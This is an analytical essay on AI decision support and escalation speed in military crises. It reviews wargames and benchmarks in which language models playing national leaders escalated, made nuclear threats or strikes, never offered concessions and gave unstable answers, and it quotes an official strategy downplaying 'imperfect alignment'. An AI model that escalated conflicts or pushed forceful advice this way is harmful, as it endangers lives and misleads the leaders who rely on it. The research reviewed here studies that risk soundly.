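US market regulators described the sequence in a joint report that September. An investment company's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace based on recent trading volume, regardless of price. Programs run by high-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This increased the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only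 about 200.

An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and began to recover. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in individual shares, some of which had changed hands for a cent. The causes are still in dispute. Prosecutors later charged a British trader, alleging that his deceptive orders had contributed to the crash.

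The same kind of loop could develop between two armed forces. Suppose each side answers the other's last move with one that is *k* times as large, for example by putting more air defence units on alert. After *n* moves, the response has changed by a factor of *k*ⁿ. Ten moves reduce it to about a third of its original size if *k* is 0.9, but make it about six times as large if *k* is 1.2. A faster tempo leads to the same result but gives governments less time to recognise the pattern. They have ten days if each move takes a day, but only 100 minutes if each takes ten minutes. By comparison, Poland took up to eleven hours to invoke Article 4 over the 2025 drone incursion.

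A flash war would be worse than a flash crash in two respects. Military forces have no equivalent of an exchange that can pause everyone's trading for five seconds, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards, as an exchange can cancel trades.

In other respects the analogy exaggerates the danger. Trading programs could buy and sell without human approval, and the trades took milliseconds. Decision support systems recommend actions that a person has to approve, and most forces need minutes or hours to move. Thousands of programs also interact constantly in a stock market, while opposing armies are out of contact most of the time. There is no well-documented case of two opponents' automated systems causing a fight by reacting to each other.

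Human approval may fail to stop an escalation loop if each officer sees only one step. A NATO officer might approve an alert because software has detected Russian radars switching on, and a Russian officer might have switched them on because of an earlier NATO alert. Both decisions look cautious, so somebody would have to look at the whole sequence to see whether one side's precautions are causing the other's. Software could help by displaying both sides' moves on one timeline. The danger is greatest where governments have already authorised automatic responses, as with some missile defences, and much lower where a unit has to wait for an order.

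### Restraint that arrives too late

A government that notices such a loop can send a message to try to stop it, but its opponent has to receive, understand and believe the message. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President Kennedy a private letter proposing a way to end the confrontation. Transmission and translation took almost 12 hours. By the time Kennedy's advisers had finished discussing a reply, Moscow had broadcast a second message with tougher terms. Kennedy chose to answer the first, and the crisis ended. The following year, the two governments set up a direct communications link, the "hotline".

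A twelve-hour delay in communication did less harm in 1962 than it might today, because the two sides were not acting every few minutes. If governments need six hours to agree on the wording of a message of restraint and deliver it, an opponent that acts every two hours will have acted three times before reading it. If software lets the opponent act every ten minutes, it will have acted 36 times, and the message may concern a situation that no longer exists.

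The message may also seem dishonest. For example, NATO might announce that it is pausing its strikes while drones it launched an hour earlier are still reaching their targets. The opponent would see the announcement as a trick to gain time. An alliance is more exposed to this problem because its members' national forces can act under their own rules. If the North Atlantic Council announced a pause and one member then shot down a drone under its national rules, the opponent might conclude that NATO had lied or that nobody was in control.

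Restraint can be ambiguous even when nothing goes wrong. If ships pull back 100 kilometres, they may be avoiding a confrontation or preparing to launch missiles from a safer distance. Decision support software can report the movement within seconds, but it cannot reliably determine why the ships moved. A system trained mainly to find threats may also display the ships' missiles more prominently than the fact that the ships are pulling back.

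Boyd's aim of confusing the opponent makes this problem worse, because a confused opponent may not recognise an offer to stop. A government may accept that risk in a war it intends to win quickly. But a government that wants to contain a border crisis needs the opponent's headquarters and communications to work well enough that the opponent can understand its messages.

Software could also speed up the signals. It can translate a message, check it for words the opponent may misread, and show which operations must stop before the announcement. All of that could probably be done before the crisis, along with agreeing on a standard message so that 32 governments no longer have to discuss every sentence.

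### When speed buys time

Advocates of AI decision support argue that it can make unintended war less likely by giving leaders more time. Software may detect the first signs of an attack days earlier than a tired analyst would. It can then sort the evidence faster, so leaders get a clear account sooner and have more time to consult allies or talk to the opponent. A defender who is hard to surprise also loses less if the opponent strikes first. In the first-strike model, this lowers *b* and gives both sides less reason to hurry.

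Clearer information can also show that a feared attack is not coming. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led US intelligence to estimate that it had only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States kept building missiles but no longer had to fear that it was hopelessly behind. In a crisis, AI could provide similar reassurance by comparing an opponent's troop movements with previous exercises and finding that the field hospitals and ammunition needed for an invasion are missing. It could also catch other software's errors. A program that compared the report on the Chinese ship with the original intelligence might have flagged the false claim before any aircraft took off.

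Faster software also does not necessarily make wars faster. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argued that AI makes prediction easier but leaves people to judge what matters. They expected wars fought with AI to involve a good deal of uncertainty and friction.

Early warning may not prevent a war that one side wants. American intelligence detected Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine months before February 2022, and governments used the time to consult one another and threaten sanctions, but Russia still invaded. The argument for early warning is stronger when escalation is unintended, because neither government wants war and both could use the extra time to avoid it.

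Whether they get that time depends on the deadline. If the first signs of an attack appear *D* hours before it would begin, and the staff need *S* hours to analyse them, leaders have

*L* = *D* − *S*

hours left to decide. The table shows an invented crisis in which *D* is 30 hours and *S* is 12.

| What changes | Warning, *D* | Staff work, *S* | Time for leaders, *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours |
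| Software speeds up the staff work | 30 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours |
| Software also detects the first signs ten hours sooner | 40 hours | 4 hours | 36 hours |
| Staff work is faster, but so are the opponent's preparations | 20 hours | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| Staff work is faster, but commanders want to act eight hours sooner | 22 hours | 4 hours | 18 hours |

Working faster gives leaders more time when the deadline depends on something the opponent cannot easily change, such as the distance a fleet has to sail or the days needed to bring up fuel. If the opponent speeds up by the same amount, or commanders use the saved hours to strike sooner, the deadline comes earlier and leaders gain no time. In the fourth row, leaders have two hours less than they had without any AI, even though their own staff works three times as fast. If they gave up the software, they would have only eight hours.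 Each side may therefore keep buying faster systems, although both would have preferred the original 18 hours.

The outcome in the last row is easier to avoid, since governments control their own commanders. They could require that part of any time saved go to a second, independent check. Many crises also have no fixed deadline, and leaders who rush anyway lose the time their software saves them. The United States could have let the Chinese ship sail for another day while analysts rechecked the report, unless the ship was close to delivering its cargo.

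### Nuclear decisions

All four routes are most dangerous when the weapons are nuclear, because there may be no chance to correct a mistake. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile launched from a submarine may take much less. After officers detect the launch and inform the president, the president may have less than ten minutes to decide whether to fire American missiles before the attack destroys them.

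False alarms have already happened without AI. On November 9, 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live American warning screens as a massive Soviet attack. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that they had detected nothing. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and reported it as a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the warning.

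Petrov's judgement about what the United States would plausibly do mattered more than the satellites' technical accuracy, and Bayes' rule, the formula for updating an estimate after new evidence, shows why. A much better system might detect 99 percent of attacks and give a false alarm in only 0.1 percent of cases without one. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack might be one in a million, a warning from this system would still be false about 999 times out of 1,000. In a severe crisis, when leaders already think the chance is 5 percent, the same warning would imply a 98 percent chance of attack. The system is equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes from the leaders' estimate of the opponent's intentions, which software is poor at making.

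Developers also have no real nuclear attacks on which to train an AI warning system. They have to train and test it on simulations, missile tests and exercises, so they cannot be sure how it would classify an unusual attack or accident. The safest use of AI is therefore probably to give officers another source of evidence, provided it does not depend on the same sensors as their existing source.

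In a 2024 article for *War on the Rocks*, Michael Depp and Scharre argued that AI in nuclear operations could have catastrophic effects if governments used it badly. Used well, it could reduce the risk by improving early warning and by making it harder to destroy a country's ability to retaliate. They thought that people had to be able to use the machine's speed without giving up their own judgement. They reassessed the subject in June 2026.

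The ability to retaliate after an attack keeps the *a*/*b* ratio high between nuclear powers. If a country has submarines that an opponent cannot find, it gains little by firing first and can wait for a second check. AI could weaken this protection if it became good at finding submarines and mobile launchers, or perhaps even if leaders only believed that it had. A government that thought its launchers would be destroyed within the hour might disperse them, and its opponent's software might then classify the dispersal as preparation for an attack.

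The Atlantic Council holds that AI alone does not shift the nuclear threshold, the point at which a government would decide to use nuclear weapons. The first-strike model gives one reason to agree, because leaders' willingness to fire depends mainly on what they stand to lose and whether their weapons would survive, and faster staff software doesn't directly change either. Several nuclear powers have also promised to keep people in control of the decision.

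But a conventional war can approach the nuclear threshold even if the threshold itself stays the same. Suppose an allied headquarters uses decision support to strike 1,000 targets in a day, and three of them are radars that Russia also relies on for nuclear warning. The officers who approve each strike may have only a few minutes to consider this, and Russian leaders may not believe that hitting the radars was an oversight. A NATO nuclear mission requires explicit approval from the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the American president and British prime minister, but a conventional strike on a radar needs no comparable political decision. Governments could reduce this risk by listing such sites before a war and requiring a senior political decision for each one. In this example, that would slow down only three of the 1,000 strikes.

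## What wargames and model tests show about escalation

Crises between nuclear powers are rare, so researchers study escalation with wargames, in which players act as governments and respond to an invented crisis. Since 2024, many of the players have been language models, the software behind chatbots. These games show which options a model picks under particular rules, but they show much less about how AI advice, or its speed, changes what human leaders do.

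### The first studies, in 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight invented countries. In each simulation, one model ran all eight for 14 turns, each representing a day. A country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

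Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training to follow instructions and avoid harm. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The simulated countries tended to arm in response to one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. They urged governments to be cautious about using such models for military or diplomatic decisions.

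Their simulations had no human players, so they could not show whether people would have done better. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a confrontation between an American aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams playing the same game.

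GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine. In some cases the models were more restrained than the experts. For example, all three were more likely to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let a new AI-enabled weapon pick targets automatically.

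The models imitated a team of people poorly. Their simulated discussions had what the paper calls a "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. It may have given more weight to protecting personnel than to avoiding escalation.

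These studies encouraged the belief that language models have a built-in tendency to escalate. Later work casts doubt on that as a general rule, although the most widely reported of the later studies seemed to confirm it.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They picked from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score, which the models could not see. For example, nuclear signalling such as an alert scored 125, the first use of tactical nuclear weapons 450, a threat of strategic nuclear attack 850 and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

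| Model | Games in which it reached 450 or more | 850 or more | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reported tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games. In it, Payne called the results "sobering".

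That description may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. A threat of strategic attack scores 850, so it counts towards the 95 percent even if nobody has fired anything. In one game, Claude justified such a threat as staying "below actual nuclear use". A weapon may therefore have exploded in fewer than 20 games.

The rules also produced some of the worst outcomes. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more forceful one, and only the affected side knew. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 had chosen actions that scored 725 and 950, and accidents raised them to all-out war. A forum post titled *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* parodies the misleading headlines that such a result can easily produce.

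Two other results are harder to dismiss. The models could make any of eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none did in about 650 decisions. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be no more than a signal, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2's highest action typically scored 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. This gives little direct support to the critics of speed, because the deadline limited the number of turns rather than the time for each decision. A model on turn 11 of 12 did not have to answer any faster than on turn 1. The approaching deadline meant that a loss would soon be final, which resembles the fear of losing by waiting in the first-strike model more than it resembles a shorter decision cycle. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the others, so Payne acknowledges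 that the effect of the deadline cannot be fully separated from the effect of the scenario.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

A much larger test in August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found that models rarely chose to use nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 questions by changing which country had to decide and adding sentences to the text. They asked eight American and Chinese models each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

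The escalation questions offered five choices: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The two nuclear options' combined share of answers ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never chose it.

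However, a model gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent, giving five identical answers 72 percent of the time, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

This instability matters to an alliance because two headquarters could give the same software the same facts and get different recommendations, which their officers might mistake for a real disagreement about the crisis. Each headquarters could ask the software the same question several times and show how the answers varied, but this takes time and gives officers more to read.

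### Tests that found more restraint

Simple changes can make a model much less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tried lowering its "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, and adding fewer than 50 words to its instructions. They ran each version ten times.

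| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Short summary of research on escalation | not given | 8% lower |
| Instruction to balance goals against risk | 4.61 | 28% lower |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% lower |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% lower |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% lower |

Telling the model about escalation barely helped, but it escalated much less when it had to write down ways to de-escalate before acting. With that instruction, nuclear attacks fell to zero. They had already been rare, at 0.08 per country in each simulation, or about six across the ten runs, so the drop to zero is based on very few events.

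Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that users can influence a model, but they tested only one model. The game also did not measure whether countries achieved goals other than avoiding escalation, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. An officer under pressure could also just as easily instruct the model to escalate.

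*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025), an earlier study, gave five models a choice between negotiating, matching an opponent's move and escalating. In the English-language versions of a maritime crisis, a border dispute and a trade route disruption, the models matched the opponent in 312 of 720 decisions, or 43 percent, and chose to escalate in only one. They were avoiding the most extreme option more than they were avoiding confrontation, so this result is less at odds with Payne's later one than it first appears.

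The wording had a large effect. In the border dispute, models matched the opponent's move 75 percent of the time when the text described possible losses and 32 percent when it described possible gains, although the odds and stakes were identical. Language may matter too, though the evidence comes from this one scenario. The models chose to escalate in none of 240 decisions in English and 12 of 245 in French. These are NATO's two official languages, so two allies might get different advice if they ask the same question in different languages.

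*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game run at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Two nuclear-armed countries had a long-standing border dispute, and AI models found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times and present the result as a reason for a proper experiment.

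### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from counting. Jensen and colleagues report the share of individual answers, while Payne's 95 percent is the share of whole games. If each decision has a probability *q* of crossing a threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* independent decisions crosses it is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

Payne's games lasted 15.7 turns on average, with two decisions per turn, so *n* is about 31. If *q* is 1 percent, 27 percent of games would include nuclear use, and if it is 2 percent, 47 percent would. The middle of the benchmark's range for choosing either a nuclear threat or nuclear use is roughly 15 percent. If *q* is 15 percent, 99 percent of games would include one or the other. At least one side made nuclear signals in every one of Payne's games.

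The length of the games therefore explains much of the difference, but probably not all of it, since 47 percent is far below 95. Decisions in a game also affect later ones. A nuclear threat on turn 5 makes the situation on turn 6 more dangerous, whereas each benchmark question is independent of the others. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) found a similar pattern in 90 simulations of how models choose targets. The average number of civilian casualties models would accept in a strike rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

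The results also depend on which options a test offers. Two of the benchmark's five choices were nuclear, so a program that picked at random would have chosen one 40 percent of the time. All eight models chose nuclear options much less often than that. Lamparth and colleagues' game had no nuclear option, so it could not have produced a nuclear war. When Jensen and colleagues let models answer "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose that answer 19 percent of the time, often to combine several options or attach conditions to one.

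The country a model plays also affects its choices. The benchmark's eight models chose nuclear options an average of 31 percent of the time when playing North Korea and 10 percent when playing the United States. This may partly reflect real differences in policy, since some countries threaten early nuclear use. But Elbaum and Panter describe an older study of 400 scenarios in which models were most aggressive as the United States or Britain, so the effect of a role in one test may not carry over to another.

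Some of Payne's scenarios cast a model as the aggressor with an opportunity that might not come again, and in one the survival of its regime depended on the outcome. A model may escalate because it follows such instructions closely. In the benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly increased the share of nuclear answers for only three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

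It is hard to say whether newer models are safer, because researchers have mostly tested each generation in a different game. GPT-3.5 was more confrontational than GPT-4 in the Taiwan game, but it behaved more like the human experts. GPT-5.2 was passive in some of Payne's games and very aggressive in others. To measure progress, someone would have to run old and new models through the same scenarios with the same instructions.

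*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes models' failure to de-escalate to the texts they are trained on. The literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept a defeat or end a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private meetings that the training data doesn't cover.

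League and Dawson instead suspect the goals built into the game. The existing evidence suggests both explanations are partly right. Different models answered identical benchmark questions differently, so the model matters. But GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently from one of Payne's scenarios to another, so the game matters too. League and Dawson propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times while varying whether it picks from a menu or writes its own moves, and whether it sets its own goals or receives them.

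More fundamentally, Panda and Reddie object that games between models provide data about models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They see more value in software that helps write scenarios or analyse what human players said. League and Dawson reply that future leaders will probably decide with AI assistance, so researchers need to know what advice it gives. This is a good reason to test the models, but it makes tests that include people even more important.

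### People who face an AI-equipped opponent

Few experiments have put people in a crisis that involves AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on two crisis games held in early 2023 with 29 players, who all had at least ten years of experience in national security. The players led a country whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far the rival had adopted AI, while the other group's estimate left this unknown. The rival's moves were scripted and became more violent in each of three rounds.

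In the first round, the two groups did not differ significantly in how forcefully they responded. Both tried to combine diplomacy with other kinds of pressure. They also gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation in the later rounds. But in the third round, after the rival launched large conventional attacks, the players who did not know about its AI chose a significantly more aggressive conventional response. Some argued that hitting hard would make up for their lack of information and end the war.

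This result is weaker evidence than it seems. CSIS reports six comparisons between the groups, and only this one was statistically significant. If AI made no difference and each comparison had the usual 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. Players also discussed the crisis with their group before they answered, so one persuasive person could have swayed many of the answers. CSIS calls for more players, including more from outside the United States.

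The groups had different information about the rival, but the game did not vary how long they had to decide or whether they had AI advice, so it is better evidence about secrecy than about speed. If the third-round result holds up, governments might reduce the danger by telling rivals something about where they use AI, but this would also reveal military information.

Lamparth and colleagues' human teams also dealt with AI, in the form of the new weapon. Some teams learned that it was highly accurate and others that it was not, and its crew's training also varied. China's behaviour significantly affected what the teams recommended, but the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training did not. With only 48 teams, however, the experiment could have missed small or moderate effects.

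The wargame that most resembles a fast-moving allied crisis took place in November 2025. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how 15 defence attachés and other senior officers from NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard with a naval escort. The game's five turns covered about 24 hours of the crisis.

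When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, complained to the UN, banned Arctic oil exports and released staged video that made Norway look like the aggressor. The allies then split between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the public argument. Some players said the AI replied so quickly that they were under constant pressure.

These reactions fit the critics' concern that a fast opponent strains an alliance, but the organisers did not run the game with a slower human opponent, who might have divided the players just as much. They were testing whether an AI could play Russia convincingly, so they did not assess how well the allies made decisions. The AI never threatened to use nuclear weapons, and Wolfe attributes its caution partly to instructions that penalised escalation. Experts on Russia thought the real government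 would be more volatile.

### Does advice change decisions?

An aggressive recommendation is dangerous only if somebody follows it. Suppose that in 20 percent of crises, software recommends a more forceful response than leaders would otherwise have chosen. If leaders follow that advice 10 percent of the time, it makes the response more forceful in one crisis in 50. If they follow it 60 percent of the time, it does so in about one in eight.

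The model tests mostly provide information about *d*, and that information is incomplete. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether a model that threatens nuclear force in 20 percent of cases is more aggressive than the officials it would advise. The software might also recommend restraint to leaders who were about to strike.

Little is known about *f*. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 572 people decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT and others with a person. Neither changed how they split the money. By contrast, Horowitz and Kahn's experiment on identifying aircraft found that some people relied too much on AI. People may be more willing to defer on a question of fact than on one about their own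 values, and a decision to retaliate involves both.

Officers may also respond differently from the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the US Military Academy with the general public on automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion (a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice).

The critics' argument about speed is mainly that leaders with less time will accept more of the software's recommendations because they cannot look for reasons to reject them. None of the crisis simulations measures this. A language model doesn't get tired or call an ally for a second opinion, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark had no option to consult allies, send a private signal or ask for more information. Leaders might skip these steps when they have less time.

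The tests suggest caution about relying on a model's advice in a crisis, because the advice can change with the wording, the role or simply another attempt. They do not show whether faster advice is safe or makes leaders escalate.

### An experiment that varies decision time

Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, recommends simplified wargames that researchers can repeat dozens or hundreds of times, giving AI decision support to some players and not others. To test the argument about speed, researchers would also have to vary how long players have to decide.

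Suppose each team has five players who represent different allied governments and must all agree before they can strike. A drone has hit an allied radar station, and an intelligence report warns that a second attack is about to begin. A separate file shows that the warning is false, but it takes ten minutes to read. The opponent has also sent a message offering to pull back.

Teams without software need 30 minutes to read the main reports. The others get an AI summary and a ranked list of options, which they can read in five minutes. Half the teams in each row have 60 minutes in total, and half have 35.

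| | 60-minute deadline | 35-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Without software | 30 minutes left to check and discuss | 5 minutes left |
| With software | 55 minutes left | 30 minutes left |

Teams without software and a 60-minute deadline have as much time left to think as teams with software and a 35-minute deadline. If the second group strikes more often, the cause is probably the software's advice and not a lack of time. Comparing the two groups with software shows the effect of time alone. Advocates expect alliances to end up in the bottom left cell, with 55 minutes to think. Critics expect commanders to use the saved time to act sooner, which puts them in the bottom right cell or leaves them with even less time.

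The researchers would record whether each team struck, opened the second file and answered the opponent's message. They could randomize whether the software ranked a strike or a diplomatic protest first. They could then compare how often teams struck under each ranking to measure how much the ranking influenced them, and whether it influenced them more under the shorter deadline.

Researchers have already built parts of what a future experiment would need. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes a game in which people received suggestions from two AI advisers and had 30 seconds for each decision. Afterwards, participants said whether that was long enough. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) uses a detailed replica of a military targeting system, which players in the future experiment could use instead of an ordinary chatbot.

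The main difficulty is the number of people. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of teams that strike in two conditions, each condition needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

teams for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. To distinguish 30 percent from 50 percent, *n* is about 90. Four conditions would require 360 teams, or 1,800 players. By the same formula, Lamparth and colleagues' 48 teams, if split into two equal groups, could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 40 percentage points. Lin-Greenberg's drone wargame had just seven teams, although its results were unusually clear-cut.

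Researchers could not recruit 1,800 senior officials, but they could run the full experiment with students and junior officers and then repeat the most important comparison with a smaller group of experienced staff. They could also let one player decide alone in some teams, to see whether the need for consensus prevents hasty strikes or only delays them. Players would know that nobody could die, so the share of teams that struck would be a poor guide to behavior in a real crisis. The differences between conditions would be more informative, because every team would play under the same artificial circumstances.

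## The race for speed and the proposals to limit it

Armed forces are adopting faster systems without waiting for such experiments, partly because each fears that its rivals will get them first. Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma, a term that John Herz introduced in 1950. When a state takes steps to protect itself, other states feel less safe and respond, and all of them may end up less secure.

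Suppose NATO buys software that lets it find and strike a mobile missile launcher within ten minutes instead of an hour. The allies want the software for defending the Baltic states. Russian planners see that it would also help NATO destroy their launchers in a surprise attack, so they allow local commanders to fire sooner. NATO can now hit the launchers faster, but it may also get less warning before the Russians fire.

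The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and a rival cannot tell which of the two a state is preparing for. Decision support software makes this especially hard to tell, because the same program can schedule an interception or a first strike.

### When trust is enough

Two simple games show when rivals could agree to slow down. In each game, two states choose between fast decisions and slow ones, which leave time for a second check and for consultation. Higher numbers are better. Each state gets 3 if both are slow and 1 if both are fast. If only one is slow, it gets 0. The games differ only in what the fast state then gets, which is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the stag hunt.

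| Own choice | If the rival is slow | If the rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, in either game | 3 | 0 |
| Fast, in the prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Fast, in the stag hunt | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by choosing speed whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival is slow and 1 instead of 0 if the rival is fast. Both states therefore choose speed and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both stayed slow. The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. In this game, a state prefers to stay slow if its rival does, and chooses speed only if it expects the rival to be fast.

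Suppose a state thinks its rival will stay slow with probability *q*. The expected results are

slow: 3*q*

fast, prisoner's dilemma: 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*

fast, stag hunt: 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*.

In the stag hunt, staying slow is better if *q* is above one half. A promise, an inspection or a hotline that raised *q* from 40 to 60 percent would therefore change the state's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, speed is always exactly one point better, even if the state is certain that its rival will stay slow. Reassurance cannot help there, because the state would still gain by exploiting a rival it trusted to stay slow.

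The states can escape the prisoner's dilemma only by changing what speed is worth. Suppose a state that secretly chooses speed against a slow rival is caught with probability *d* and then loses *c* points. It now expects 4 − *dc* points. If *dc* is more than 1, this is less than the 3 points it would get by staying slow, so the game becomes a stag hunt and reassurance can work. But if *d* is only 20 percent, the penalty has to exceed 5 points, which is more than the best outcome is worth. Getting caught is also unlikely. Satellite images can show how many missile launchers a state has, but not whether a headquarters still requires a second officer to approve each strike, and a software update could remove that step overnight.

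Which game governments are playing depends on what a faster force can win. In the 2026 campaign, the United States struck thousands of targets in a country that could not respond on the same scale, which looks more like a 4. Two nuclear powers with submarines that would survive an attack are probably closer to the stag hunt, because a fast first strike would still bring retaliation. Even then, a government that would happily stay slow may choose speed because it wrongly believes that its rival wants to exploit it.

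### American and Chinese evidence of a race

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the American position on January 9, 2026, in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins". He ordered officials to get new commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth also ordered officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification.

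One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, covers decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Its managers have to report every month on how quickly they deploy software and complete operational cycles. Hegseth also asked for measures of use, mission impact and the models' "objectivity", but the unclassified text includes no measure of errors or near misses. He was explicit about the trade-off: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." (Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what its operators intend.)

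The U.S. Navy has a similar strategy. Acting Secretary Hung Cao described it as a roadmap to an "AI-first" fleet that makes "faster, better decisions".

China's 2019 defence white paper announced that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chinese strategists also call this "intelligentized" warfare, the stage after mechanised and networked warfare, when AI shapes command as well as weapons. In October 2022, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Elsa Kania's 2017 study *Battlefield Singularity* describes how closely Chinese military thinkers followed American AI programmes. One of these thinkers, Chen Hanghui of the army's command college, predicted that people would eventually be unable to keep up with combat and would have to leave many decisions to machines.

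Gregory Allen, an American analyst who spoke with Chinese officials and scholars, reported in 2019 that they feared AI would make misperception and unintentional escalation more likely. One scholar at a military think tank privately favoured something similar to arms control. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, the Chinese government urged major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. This position also suits a country trying to catch up, so the paper is weaker evidence of restraint than the private remarks.

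Chinese experts have also doubted that their own forces are ready. CSET's 2024 study *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found concerns about data, sensors, networks and the reliability of AI systems. The articles are several years old, and Chinese models have improved greatly since then. But they show how overestimating an opponent can drive a race, with American officials hurrying to stay ahead of a military whose own experts think it is struggling.

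### Is it really an arms race?

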